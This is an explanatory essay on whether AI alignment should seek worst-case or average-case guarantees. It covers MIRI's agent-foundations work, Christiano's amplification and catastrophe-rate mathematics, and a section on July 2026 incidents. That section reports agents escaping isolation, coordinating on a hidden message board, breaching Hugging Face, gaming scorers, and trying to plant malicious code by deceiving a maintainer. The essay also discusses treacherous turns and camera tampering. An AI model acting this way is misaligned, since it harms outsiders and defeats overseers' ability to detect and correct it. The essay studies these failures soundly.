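# Worst-Case Guarantees and Average-Case Performance as Goals of AI Alignment Research

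## The two research programs and the kinds of guarantee they could seek

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Part of the field works on systems that would surpass people in most kinds of thinking. One mistake by such a system might leave nobody able to correct it, which makes reliability a difficult question. Researchers can seek good average-case performance, meaning good results across the cases a system typically encounters, or a worst-case guarantee, meaning a bound on the harm in any case, however rare.

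Two research programs active in the 2010s held that good average behaviour would not make a powerful system safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, looked for designs that people could understand well enough to trust under all conditions. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), looked for trained systems that would never fail malignly, that is, by competently pursuing a goal nobody intended. Both spoke of worst cases, but in slightly different senses.

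### What each program was trying to build

MIRI publicly set out its program in a technical report, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The report named three challenges: creating an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making the agent cooperate while its programmers fix their early mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein thought the first challenge offered the most questions that researchers could work on immediately, and they grouped those questions into four topics under the name "highly reliable agent designs", or HRAD. Work on realistic world-models concerns an agent that has to learn about a world that contains the agent itself. Decision theory is the study of idealized procedures for choosing. Logical uncertainty is the problem of reasoning well without enough computing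 power to draw every consequence of what one knows. Vingean reflection is the problem of reasoning about agents smarter than the reasoner.

HRAD research was meant to produce the theory designers would need to know what they were building, rather than instructions for building a working machine. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, call HRAD one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. They found that its supporters give several different accounts of how the theory would lower the risk. They count logical induction, a 2016 formalism for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before they are proved or refuted, among HRAD's results.

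Christiano instead started with existing machine learning. He assumed that people would build powerful AI with roughly present methods, and he sought a way to align it without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. He called this approach prosaic AI alignment and developed it in essays from 2016 onward. Its central construction is iterated amplification, which uses an AI system to help people supervise its successor. He also wanted the result to be competitive, since people may not use a safe method that costs far more than an unsafe one. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an explainer written by an admirer of the program, with which Christiano had no major disagreements, lists "worst-case guarantees" among the agenda's major open problems. This heading covers robustness to unfamiliar inputs and to inputs that an adversary has chosen.

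### Training, oversight and the ways they can mislead

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. At the start of training they produce useless outputs. A loss function gives each output a score, higher for worse, and gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, which small change would lower the average score over a batch of examples. It moves all the parameters a little in that direction and repeats the step, perhaps millions of times. With θ for the parameters and η for the step size, one step is

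θ ← θ − η · ∇ (average loss over the batch).

Gradient descent reduces the average loss over whatever examples the trainers supplied. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand or has to know what they are.

The training distribution is the set of possible inputs those examples come from, with a probability attached to each. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the inputs the model receives in use, as when a driving system trained on dry roads encounters snow. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* agenda treats this as an open research problem. It describes a model that achieves low training loss but acts unsafely elsewhere, for instance after a shift in the inputs or when an adversary supplies a worst-case prompt.

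Many tasks have no formula for the loss, so the training signal has to come from an overseer, the person or process that evaluates the model's outputs. Developers of chat systems commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and those predictions become the reward. The safety rationale, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), is that if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training shifts probability mass toward safer outputs. This makes unsafe outputs less likely but does not rule them out.

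Human ratings are also of little use when a model writes a plan that no rater can follow. Christiano proposed amplification to address this problem. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to the model M. For example, to determine whether a long contract contains a dangerous clause, H could give each chapter to a copy of M, ask follow-up questions about how the clauses interact, and assemble an answer that neither H nor M would have reached alone. M is then trained to imitate Amp(M). Using the improved M in the same procedure produces a stronger Amp(M) to imitate, and the cycle repeats.

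In the limit, M would reproduce an enormous tree of humans consulting humans, which Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger notes that reaching this limit would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so any model trained in practice would only approximate HCH. Amp(M) can also oversee M, searching it for dangerous behaviour more skilfully than an unaided person could, and this second role is the useful one for guarantees.

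The overseer hopes to find a corrigible system, one that tolerates or even helps with corrections and safeguards, so that people can still repair it if it is flawed. It fears a treacherous turn, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when a system behaves well while it is weak or watched, then causes harm once it can succeed. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a similar case, an AI engineering assistant that avoids proposing a doomsday device throughout its training but looks for a chance to propose one when the damage would be real. Such a system, which ARC calls deceptively aligned, could pass every test.

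### Three guarantees

Let M be the trained model and x an input. Let L(M, x) be a loss, a number that is higher when M's response to x is worse. L need not be the loss used to train M. Let D be a probability distribution over inputs, and let τ be a threshold above which a loss counts as catastrophic.

An average-case guarantee bounds the expected loss:

E_D[L(M, x)] ≤ ε.

The left side is the sum of the losses on all inputs, each multiplied by that input's probability under D. D is usually the training distribution.

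A tail-probability guarantee bounds how often things go very wrong:

P_D(L(M, x) > τ) ≤ δ.

ARC tries to estimate this quantity, with a catastrophe detector C in place of the loss and threshold. C marks each output as catastrophic or not, so the quantity becomes P_D(C(M(x))).

A worst-case guarantee has no probability in it:

max L(M, x) ≤ τ, over every x in a set S.

One bad member of S breaks the claim, and it makes no difference how seldom that member turns up.

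Two imaginary models show how far these measures can differ. Suppose D produces one peculiar request with probability one in a million and ordinary requests otherwise, and the catastrophic threshold is 100.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary requests | 1 | 2 |
| Loss on the peculiar request | 1,000 | 2 |
| Expected loss | 1.001 | 2 |
| Probability of a loss above 100 | 1 in a million | 0 |
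| Maximum loss | 1,000 | 2 |

Model A's expected loss is 0.999999 × 1 + 0.000001 × 1,000, or about 1.001. This is about half of B's, even though only A fails catastrophically. If the peculiar request had probability zero under D because nobody thought of it when collecting data, A would also pass the tail-probability test perfectly. Only the maximum loss over a set S that includes the request would still reveal the failure.

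In principle, expected loss can reflect a rare catastrophe if the loss assigned to it is large enough. If that loss were ten million instead of 1,000, A's expected loss would rise to about 11, worse than B's. But trainers estimate the expectation from samples rather than computing it. A sample of 10,000 requests from D has about a 1% chance of including the peculiar one. If it doesn't, A's measured average is exactly 1, however large the loss from the catastrophe would be.

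Some inequalities connect the measures. If losses are never negative, Markov's inequality gives P_D(L > τ) ≤ E_D[L]/τ. For Model A, this gives a bound of about 1%, while the true rate is one in a million, so an average-case bound constrains the tail, but only loosely. With τ at 100, certifying a rate of one in a million this way would require an average loss of 0.0001 or less. A bound on the maximum loss over everything D can produce also bounds the average, but it may not be useful. A model that returns a blank page for every request could keep its losses below 100 without helping anyone.

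For that reason Christiano used two measures from early on. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) he modelled an agent that acts over a sequence of episodes, each producing a transcript of observations and actions and a reward between 0 and 1. During training the learner may ask an oracle, in the simplest version a human reviewer, whether a given transcript is catastrophic. In real use it cannot ask, and one catastrophic transcript means failure. He judged an algorithm by its probability of catastrophic failure and by its total reward assuming no such failure, and compared it with the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. The model assumes that some policies stay safe whatever happens in the environment. It therefore sets a worst-case ideal but scores the learner with a probability, a mixture that is common in the literature. Daniel Ziegler, in *Training for Very High Reliability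 with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, said that a system probably has to get things right "every time, or very close to every time", a phrase that covers two different guarantees, never failing and very rarely failing.

Engineers who run large web services use a measure similar to the tail measure. They choose a percentile and measure the loss there, for example the delay that 99% of requests stay under. A commenter on *Worst case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay by the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris, suggested that machine learning neglects such measures between the average and the worst case. But a percentile measure ignores losses beyond the chosen percentile, so even at the 99.999th percentile Model A still scores 1 and beats B.

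Some guarantees assume no distribution D. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano said he preferred these because assumptions about where the data come from are very hard to work with. An online guarantee covers any sequence of T cases, even one that an adversary picks. It bounds the learner's regret, meaning its total loss minus the total loss of the best rule in some comparison class, and the bound grows more slowly than T. The guarantee is worst-case over sequences, but it limits only the total regret, not the loss on any single case. If each loss lies between 0 and 1 and regret grows like the square root of T, a million cases leave room for 1,000 units of excess loss, which could be 1,000 complete failures. The learner meets the bound by adjusting after its mistakes, and a catastrophe may leave it no chance to adjust.

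### What a failure rate means over many actions

A one-in-a-million failure rate sounds like safety, and for a person making a few decisions a day it would be. An AI system in wide use acts far more often. If each action fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a million and n is a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. At ten million actions, it exceeds 99.99%. To keep it under 1% over a million actions, p has to be about one in a hundred million.

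The chance of at least one failure depends heavily on whether failures are independent. It is never more than n × p, but it can be much lower if failures cluster. A system that misbehaves only on one particular day might run for years without incident and then fail thousands of times within hours. Its average failure rate per action could be the same as that of a system whose failures are spread out over those years. Clustered failures might even be preferable when people can repair the harms one at a time, but in a treacherous turn the system clusters its failures deliberately.

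Suppose instead that a developer tests the system n times, sees no failures, and wants to know how high the true failure rate p could be. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above 3/n, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

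- 1,000 clean tests support a bound of 0.3%.
- 3 million clean tests support one in a million, which, as above, still permits a 63% chance of failure over a million actions.
- 300 million clean tests support one in a hundred million.

If a system passes n tests without a failure and then takes N actions in the world, the bound on the expected number of failures is 3N/n. A developer who wants that bound below 0.01 needs more than 300 tests for every action the system will ever take. This may be feasible for a narrow device with a short working life, but it is hard to see how sampling alone could be enough for a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users. ARC wants to look inside the network instead because, when the failure probability is very low, even billions of samples may contain no failures. ARC later described a plan to estimate the frequency of catastrophe and train the model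 until the estimate is acceptably small.

The bound of 3/n also holds only for D, the distribution that supplied the tests. D can be more demanding than ordinary traffic. ARC proposes treating a red team, a group that hunts for inputs on which the model behaves badly, as a process that generates inputs, and so as a distribution with its own failure rate. The model may still face inputs outside that distribution. Frontier models answer the great majority of ordinary requests without trouble, but Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that even these models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that an attacker writes to get round a model's safety training, despite concerted efforts to make them robust.

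The gap is widest where the model can tell the two distributions apart. Suppose it recognises tests and behaves well in all of them. Three billion clean tests then support a bound of one in a billion on failures during tests, but no bound on failures afterwards. More tests of the same kind would only tighten the bound on test failures. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the general difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI must reject catastrophic options in real situations that nobody can safely create as tests.

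### What the worst case is a worst case of

A worst case is always the worst within some set of possibilities, and the phrase "worst case" tends to leave that set unstated. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay argued that a learning problem is usually impossible if everything about it is as bad as possible, because past data are no guide to future data without some regularity in the world. One therefore has to choose which facet to treat pessimistically. Another commenter replied that some goals remain sensible even under broad pessimism, and hoped that not having a robot deliberately murder its owner would be one of them.

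The most familiar choice is to take the worst case over inputs. The trained model stays fixed, and an adversary or nature picks what it sees. This is the maximum over S defined above, with S wide enough to include jailbreaks, unfamiliar situations and long histories of interaction. S still needs a boundary. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano counts a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible and ones people have a right to expect it to handle. A reader's comment under the essay shows why the judge must look at decisions. If the judge looked only at outcomes and nature could do anything computable, nature could produce a disaster whatever the agent did, so no policy would pass.

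Pessimism about capability, by contrast, means considering one design at different levels of power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed the extreme version in 2016, the *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. Under this test, a design should stay aligned or fail safely even if the system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome by choosing it. He did not claim that this would happen, but argued that designers should not make safety depend on a guess about what the system cannot do. For example, a plan in which programmers watch for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button works only if the gains come slowly enough for a person to react. Yudkowsky's alternative is a system that detects the new capability itself and pauses until somebody has approved its use.

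Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, drew finer distinctions in *Robustness to Scale* (2018). A proposal is robust to scaling up if its safety does not depend on the system being too weak to find some unwelcome strategy. It is robust to scaling down if it fails gracefully when the system is less able than the designer assumed. Robustness to relative scale concerns systems with parts that check one another. If the part that suggests plans becomes more capable than the part that checks them, the plans that get chosen may be those that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Garrabrant acknowledged that full robustness is very difficult and that people may have to rely on systems without it, taking care not to push them too far.

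Christiano's later work is instead pessimistic about what neural networks learn, how they generalize, and how this changes as they grow. Most proposals depend on these facts, which are largely unknown. In *My research methodology* (2021), he looks for training methods that avoid "egregious misalignment", his term for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, however those facts turn out. The object being tested is now a training procedure, and the adversary is anyone who can tell a plausible story in which it produces a treacherous model.

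Christiano's first example is training on human feedback. An AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after each action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI then searches for plans whose videos they would rate highly. If the AI's model of the world is better than the raters', there may be a plan that quietly gathers resources, tampers with the cameras and stages a scene more attractive than any real future, and the search will find it. Christiano did not know whether or when this would happen in practice, but he thought it likely eventually. For his purposes, a coherent story of how a method could fail was enough to reject it and look for another. He put the chance of finding a strategy for which no such story exists at 25 to 50%.

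People also make worst-case assumptions for different reasons, which Shlegeris thinks they often confuse. Sometimes an opponent is searching for a flaw, as an unaligned AI might search for a harmful plan that its human reviewers will miss. Even if few of the possible plans are harmful, the AI may find one. Sometimes nothing is searching for harm, but most of what a training process could produce is bad. The proportion matters here, because if half of the policies that training might find were aligned, the chance of a good outcome would be one half. And sometimes the assumption is a convenience, as when a cryptographer assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message so that the solution also covers every milder case. The objection that a scenario is far-fetched needs a different answer in each of these situations. Christiano's stories about learning are closest to the cryptographer's assumption,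 whereas a guarantee over inputs matters most when someone or something is choosing those inputs with ill intent.

The two programs emphasized different guarantees. MIRI's writers mostly asked whether a design would stay safe as the system became far more capable than its makers, though Soares and Fallenstein also wanted it to behave well in situations the programmers never envisioned. Christiano asked that a trained model never fail malignly on any input, and when judging training methods he also let the unknown facts about learning vary. Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. Checking a trained model on every possible input and finding no catastrophic output would show that this model never fails catastrophically, but not that a successor ten times as large would be safe. Garrabrant describes the reverse case, a system that acts only in ways its predictions of human beings would approve.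 With perfect predictions, it takes only actions people would endorse. At a realistic level of ability, its predictions are slightly off, the errors multiply as it stacks one predicted human on another, and it can end up optimizing for a goal that looks random.

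## The argument that good average performance is not enough

MIRI and Christiano asked for different guarantees, but they distrusted average performance for much the same reasons. Their shared argument has four premises.

1. Some failures are permanent, so a single one can be too many.
2. The situations a system meets in use differ from those in its training.
3. Strong optimization, by the system or by other people and machines, seeks out the rare cases where a design is wrong.
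4. The failures that matter most may not appear in tests.

The conclusion is that a bound on average loss does not establish safety. Each premise gives a different reason why the average-case guarantee E_D[L(M, x)] ≤ ε is not enough. If one failure can be permanent, a single very large loss may outweigh any number of small reductions in loss elsewhere. If the inputs in use come from a distribution other than D, the guarantee bounds the wrong average. If someone picks inputs to cause harm, the expected loss approaches the maximum, because all the probability moves onto the worst inputs. And if tests miss the worst failures, the developer has only a low sample mean, which does not bound the true average.

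The argument can do without some of these premises, but it needs the first, that some failures are permanent. If every failure were repairable, a system could fail in many unexpected ways and its developers would fix it each time. The first premise is not enough by itself, however. If some failures were permanent but the other three premises were false, a developer could assign permanent failure an enormous loss, test on exactly the inputs the system would meet, and reduce the average loss until such failures were rare enough. Average-case methods would then be enough, though they would require a great many tests.

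### When repeated correction is enough

A lot of what AI systems do is low-stakes. Christiano uses the term for settings where people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about how the system behaves over a period long enough to collect new data and retrain it. A music recommender is an example. When a new genre shifts its inputs, it may recommend badly for a week, but this hardly matters because listeners skip the songs, the skips become training data, and the next version does better.

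There is a bound behind this intuition, a relative of the online guarantees described earlier. Let ρ be the most damage that one decision can do, k the number of decisions that pass before the developer can retrain on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with an aligned system of similar ability, within a constant multiple of

ρ · k · √T.

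If the constant is 1, no decision can cost more than a cent, and retraining lags by 100 decisions, then the limit over a million decisions is 0.01 × 100 × 1,000, or $1,000. That is a tenth of a cent per decision. If one decision could cost ten billion dollars, the limit would be a quadrillion dollars, which is several years of world output and too large for the bound to be useful.

Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for gradient descent when the loss function is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, but Christiano expected, without a proof, that something similar would hold for them because the experiments he knew of were consistent with it.

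A system can also do harm when the stakes are low. Retraining helps only if the overseer can tell good decisions from bad ones. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days, but where things still go badly wrong in small pieces that nobody understands. The low-stakes assumption removes the need to foresee every strange input, but the overseer still has to supply a good training signal.

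In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can do more damage than any later retraining could make up for. The most serious failure is one that disables the means of correction. Ordinarily, when a model handles a new situation badly, its mistake becomes a useful training example, but not if the model has stopped the people or shut down the machines that would have retrained it.

Developers can try to make more of their work low-stakes by catching failures before release. Anthropic described one such plan on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025. Developers would audit a model at several points during fine-tuning, using many methods in parallel. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look quickly for the approximate cause, rewind the fine-tuning and try again. A misaligned model in the laboratory would then be a repairable mistake, but only if the audits detected the misalignment before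 the model did lasting harm.

### Two incidents in July 2026

Two sets of cyber-security tests in the summer of 2026 raised doubts about both conditions. In one, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set agents a challenge on a simulated network, where an agent typically has to find protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

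AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI's security team noticed odd traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being vigilant.

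Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and later agents found and reused things an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent trials. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

The other incident was far bigger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in an internal evaluation got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can exploit flaws in software. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI investigating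 what the agents did. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, all supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

The dates are relevant to permanent failure because they show how long correction can take. One OpenAI team saw agents using such a board in late May. In early July, the security team rebuilt the affected service after an outage. This happened to wipe the board, which the people in charge didn't know existed. Evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had another one. The attack on Hugging Face started on 11 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day.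 A delay like this means a large k in the formula above. OpenAI says that the monitors it now has in place would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach, but it was not running them on these evaluations.

Neither incident was a permanent catastrophe. Some private test data ended up in a public dataset, which is hard to reverse, but both organisations stopped the activity and continued working. The incidents support the weaker claim that agents can act against outsiders before their developers notice. They also make the distinction between testing and use less clear, because the harm occurred during the tests. A plan of audit and repair relies on that distinction.

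These incidents are better evidence that behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to behaviour in another. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, so a developer who assumed the same rate in both settings could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. In this case the model looked worse in the evaluation than in ordinary use, which is less worrying than the reverse. A system that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards would support the premise about shift more strongly, but these incidents don't include one.

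Small changes in the task seem to have mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible by accident. At AISI, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents in other runs broke the rules even with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had not been clear with earlier alignment-trained models that such an instruction was necessary.

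The agents' motives are harder to establish. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, thought the agent “wasn’t trying to break things”. Fortune described the agents as looking for answers to the test. The later inquiry by Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary under the same title, adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical in their reasoning and refused to take part. AISI cannot say when its agents thought the situation was real and when they thought it was a fictional exercise.

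A harmful act does not prove a malign goal. A failure is malign in Christiano's sense only if the system competently pursues a goal nobody intended. The Hugging Face agents partly fit this description, since they were competent and getting a pass from the scorer is a different goal from solving the task. But they may have had no settled aim beyond the test in front of them. The inquiry was also limited to one week and about 1,300 transcripts, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

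### Search, and whether training has an adversary

MIRI's argument is that even very rare errors can matter, because a strong search doesn't sample cases at random. Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* illustrates this by drawing random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeping the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the number kept is about as likely to lie near 0 as near 1. With ten thousand draws, it is almost certain to lie near 1, because that end is slightly further away. If the target is changed to 0.501, it is almost certain to lie near 0 instead. An error of 0.002 in the target therefore has no noticeable effect on a weak search but reverses the result of a strong one. Strong optimization makes it important to distinguish a probability of 99.99% from 100%, which in Garrabrant's rough comparison is what mathematicians are good at, while scientists are good at distinguishing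 0.01% from 99.99%.

Neural networks contain errors that such a search could find. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a network that had to tell whether a point in a high-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. The network was almost always right. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, which in some directions passed inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so the network mislabeled some points.

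A simplified version shows how thoroughly sampling can miss this. Suppose the space has 500 dimensions and the network calls a point “inner” whenever

1.1x₁² + 0.8(x₂² + … + x₅₀₀²) < 1.

On the inner sphere the squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so the left side equals 0.8 + 0.3x₁², and the network is wrong only where x₁² exceeds two thirds. A random point's squared length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the chance that x₁² is that large is below one in 10¹⁰⁰. In practice, random testing will never find the error, and the expected loss is almost zero. But someone who can see how the network's score changes can find a misclassified point by moving along the sphere in the direction that raises the score.

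People also search for one another's weak spots, and societies mostly keep functioning without a theory of the human mind. This is some reason not to treat every such search as fatal. It may be less reassuring when one side is much better at searching than the other, which is the case researchers in both programs had in mind.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objects that AI training contains no such searcher. His *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) criticises Yudkowsky for reasoning about alignment as if it were computer security. Pope argues that a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because the attackers adapt to it. Gradient descent will not adapt to defeat a training method, so he considers a method that yields an AI with human-compatible values 99% of the time very close to a full solution.

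Pope concedes that users attack systems after release and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but he says an AI that nobody has built yet cannot sabotage the research. He also denies that good values require perfect robustness, because enough pain or starvation would make any person act badly, however moral they are. For Pope, the important question is whether a system steers towards the inputs that would break its values or away from them.

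Shlegeris had already accepted the main point in 2021. In *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* he says that gradient descent is not trying to kill anybody, so if a few misaligned models could survive training, what matters is how common they are. He admits that until the day before he wrote the essay, he had confused this with the case where a misaligned AI already exists. Such an AI will look for any way through the checks, so removing only some of them achieves very little.

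The reply to Pope must therefore be that a search for high scores, such as gradient descent, finds mistakes in the scoring whether or not anyone means harm. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers the helper models that developers use in training, such as the model that predicts human ratings. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper that directly supplies its training signal than one that only inspects it while training pursues a goal largely independent of the result. Pope himself says that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, and that this is not easy because they often don't know exactly what a learned reward function rewards. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that during one training run behind the model chiefly responsible, attempts to cheat by probing the test environment became more frequent, and training then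 reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to what the agents did in July.

Pope's 99% is a share of training runs, not of actions. The remaining 1% would produce systems that do search for flaws, and if many developers train many systems, somebody will eventually get one. It is also unclear how anyone would measure the 99%, since a model with bad values might pass the same tests as a model with good ones, particularly if it could recognise them as tests.

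Even so, the objection partly weakens the argument. Nothing attacks the training method itself, so it need not be flawless as a cipher must be. The premise about search does hold for the scoring system during training and for the finished model in the world. How much it matters in those two cases depends largely on how often training produces a system that aims to evade its overseers, and Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about that.

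### Which reasons for pessimism call for a worst-case goal

Shlegeris's essay gives six reasons for assuming that things go as badly as they could, but they don't all lead to the same kind of goal.

| Reason for assuming the worst | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Someone is searching for the flaw | A worst-case goal, covering whatever the searcher can reach |
| Most of what the process could produce is bad | Making bad results less common |
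| A solution should hold under as many conditions as possible | A cautious method of research |
| Effort makes the most difference in certain scenarios | A choice of what to work on |
| Many unlikely things could each ruin the outcome | A limit on their combined probability |
| People plan too optimistically | More pessimistic forecasts |

The frequency of bad cases is irrelevant only when something is searching for a flaw. Rejecting the argument that good average performance is not enough requires showing that nothing is selecting for bad actions, that no such actions exist, or that they are too well hidden for even a capable opponent to find. When most available results are bad but nothing is selecting for them, raising the share of good results is real progress.

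The reason about effort can even support working on optimistic scenarios. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success p follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises with progress on alignment and falls with the difficulty of the problem. The slope of this curve is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, so the same piece of progress raises p roughly 25 times as much at 50%. A researcher should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than expected if they think success is likely, and better than expected if they think failure is likely. Neither case gives them a reason to aim at the worst possible scenario.

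Shlegeris imagines a terrorist joining the people who label the training data and poisoning it, as an example of an unlikely event that could ruin the outcome. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he thinks there may be a hundred stories about as plausible, and that somebody should work through them. The aim is to make the total risk small, which is a tail-probability goal even if each fix looks like worst-case thinking. Shlegeris also credits Ryan Greenblatt with suggesting that people tend to plan too optimistically. This is a reason to distrust one's estimates, but it is little help in choosing which guarantee to seek.

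Mary Phuong proposed separating the question of when people should believe that things will go badly from the question of when they should focus their effort on the possibilities in which things go badly. It can make sense to work on those possibilities without believing that they will happen. For instance, researchers who design a form of adversarial training may assume that they have no tools for looking inside the model. Shlegeris says they assume this because they want a method that would still work if such tools turned out to be poor, not because they believe it.

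A cryptographer who assumes that someone is eavesdropping is in the same position. Even if the cryptographer fails, they learn that someone must keep the eavesdropper off the line by other means.

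## What MIRI means by high reliability

MIRI borrowed much of its attitude from cryptography, but its technical agenda states the aim more generally. Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents that would reason well and behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers". They illustrated the difficulty with a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. The experiment used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to make an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution, because nobody would have thought to include the other computers.

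Soares and Fallenstein concluded that a system smarter than its makers needs more than extensive testing and a gut feeling that it will keep working. They also wanted a formal understanding of exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why that particular system should be expected to solve it. Work on the second question has to wait for a practical design, but they thought researchers could start on the first immediately.

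Chess was their model for how this could work. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized solution, which is to list every possible continuation as a tree and work backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but the idea defines what a good move is, so a programmer can say what a practical shortcut approximates and where it will go wrong. For example, a program that looks six moves ahead and then counts the pieces will misjudge a position where the decisive capture comes on the seventh move.

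Nothing comparable existed for general intelligence, and the HRAD problems were attempts to fill the gaps. Researchers worked on logical uncertainty because standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly how a machine works also knows what it will do. Decision theory has to define what would happen if a deterministic program chose differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, ordinary causal reasoning holds the copy's choice fixed and recommends betrayal, although the copy is certain to make the same choice as the agent.

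### Trusting a smarter successor

Vingean reflection, MIRI's name for the problem of reasoning about successors, shows most clearly how theory was supposed to produce reliability. People may build a superintelligent system indirectly, by building a less capable one that improves itself or designs its replacement. The outcome then depends on how well the first system judges the changes it makes. If each of 1,000 changes independently has a 99.9% chance of preserving the system's goals, the chance that all of them do is about 37%.

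Because the successor is smarter, the parent cannot check it by working out what it would do in every situation, and has to reason in general terms about how it chooses. Soares and Fallenstein began with formal logic because people already use logical methods where they want very high reliability, as in autopilot software.

Suppose the parent reasons from a set of axioms T, and the successor will take an action only after proving from T that the action is safe. To approve this design, the parent would like to establish, for every statement φ that the successor might prove:

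if T proves φ, then φ is true.

This conditional seems to express only trust in one's own reasoning. By Löb's theorem, a result closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T strong enough for arithmetic can prove the conditional only for those φ that T can prove anyway. The parent therefore cannot approve the successor's proofs as a group. It would have to establish the safety of each action itself, which defeats the purpose of building something smarter. It could instead give the successor weaker axioms that it can prove sound, but then each generation would have weaker axioms than its parent.

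Soares and Fallenstein reported partial solutions in toy models, and found that much of the difficulty carried over to early systems that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. This work is a useful warning that an apparently harmless principle, trusting a successor because it reasons as you do, can lead to contradictions when stated exactly, but it doesn't show that a real AI system would get stuck on this problem.

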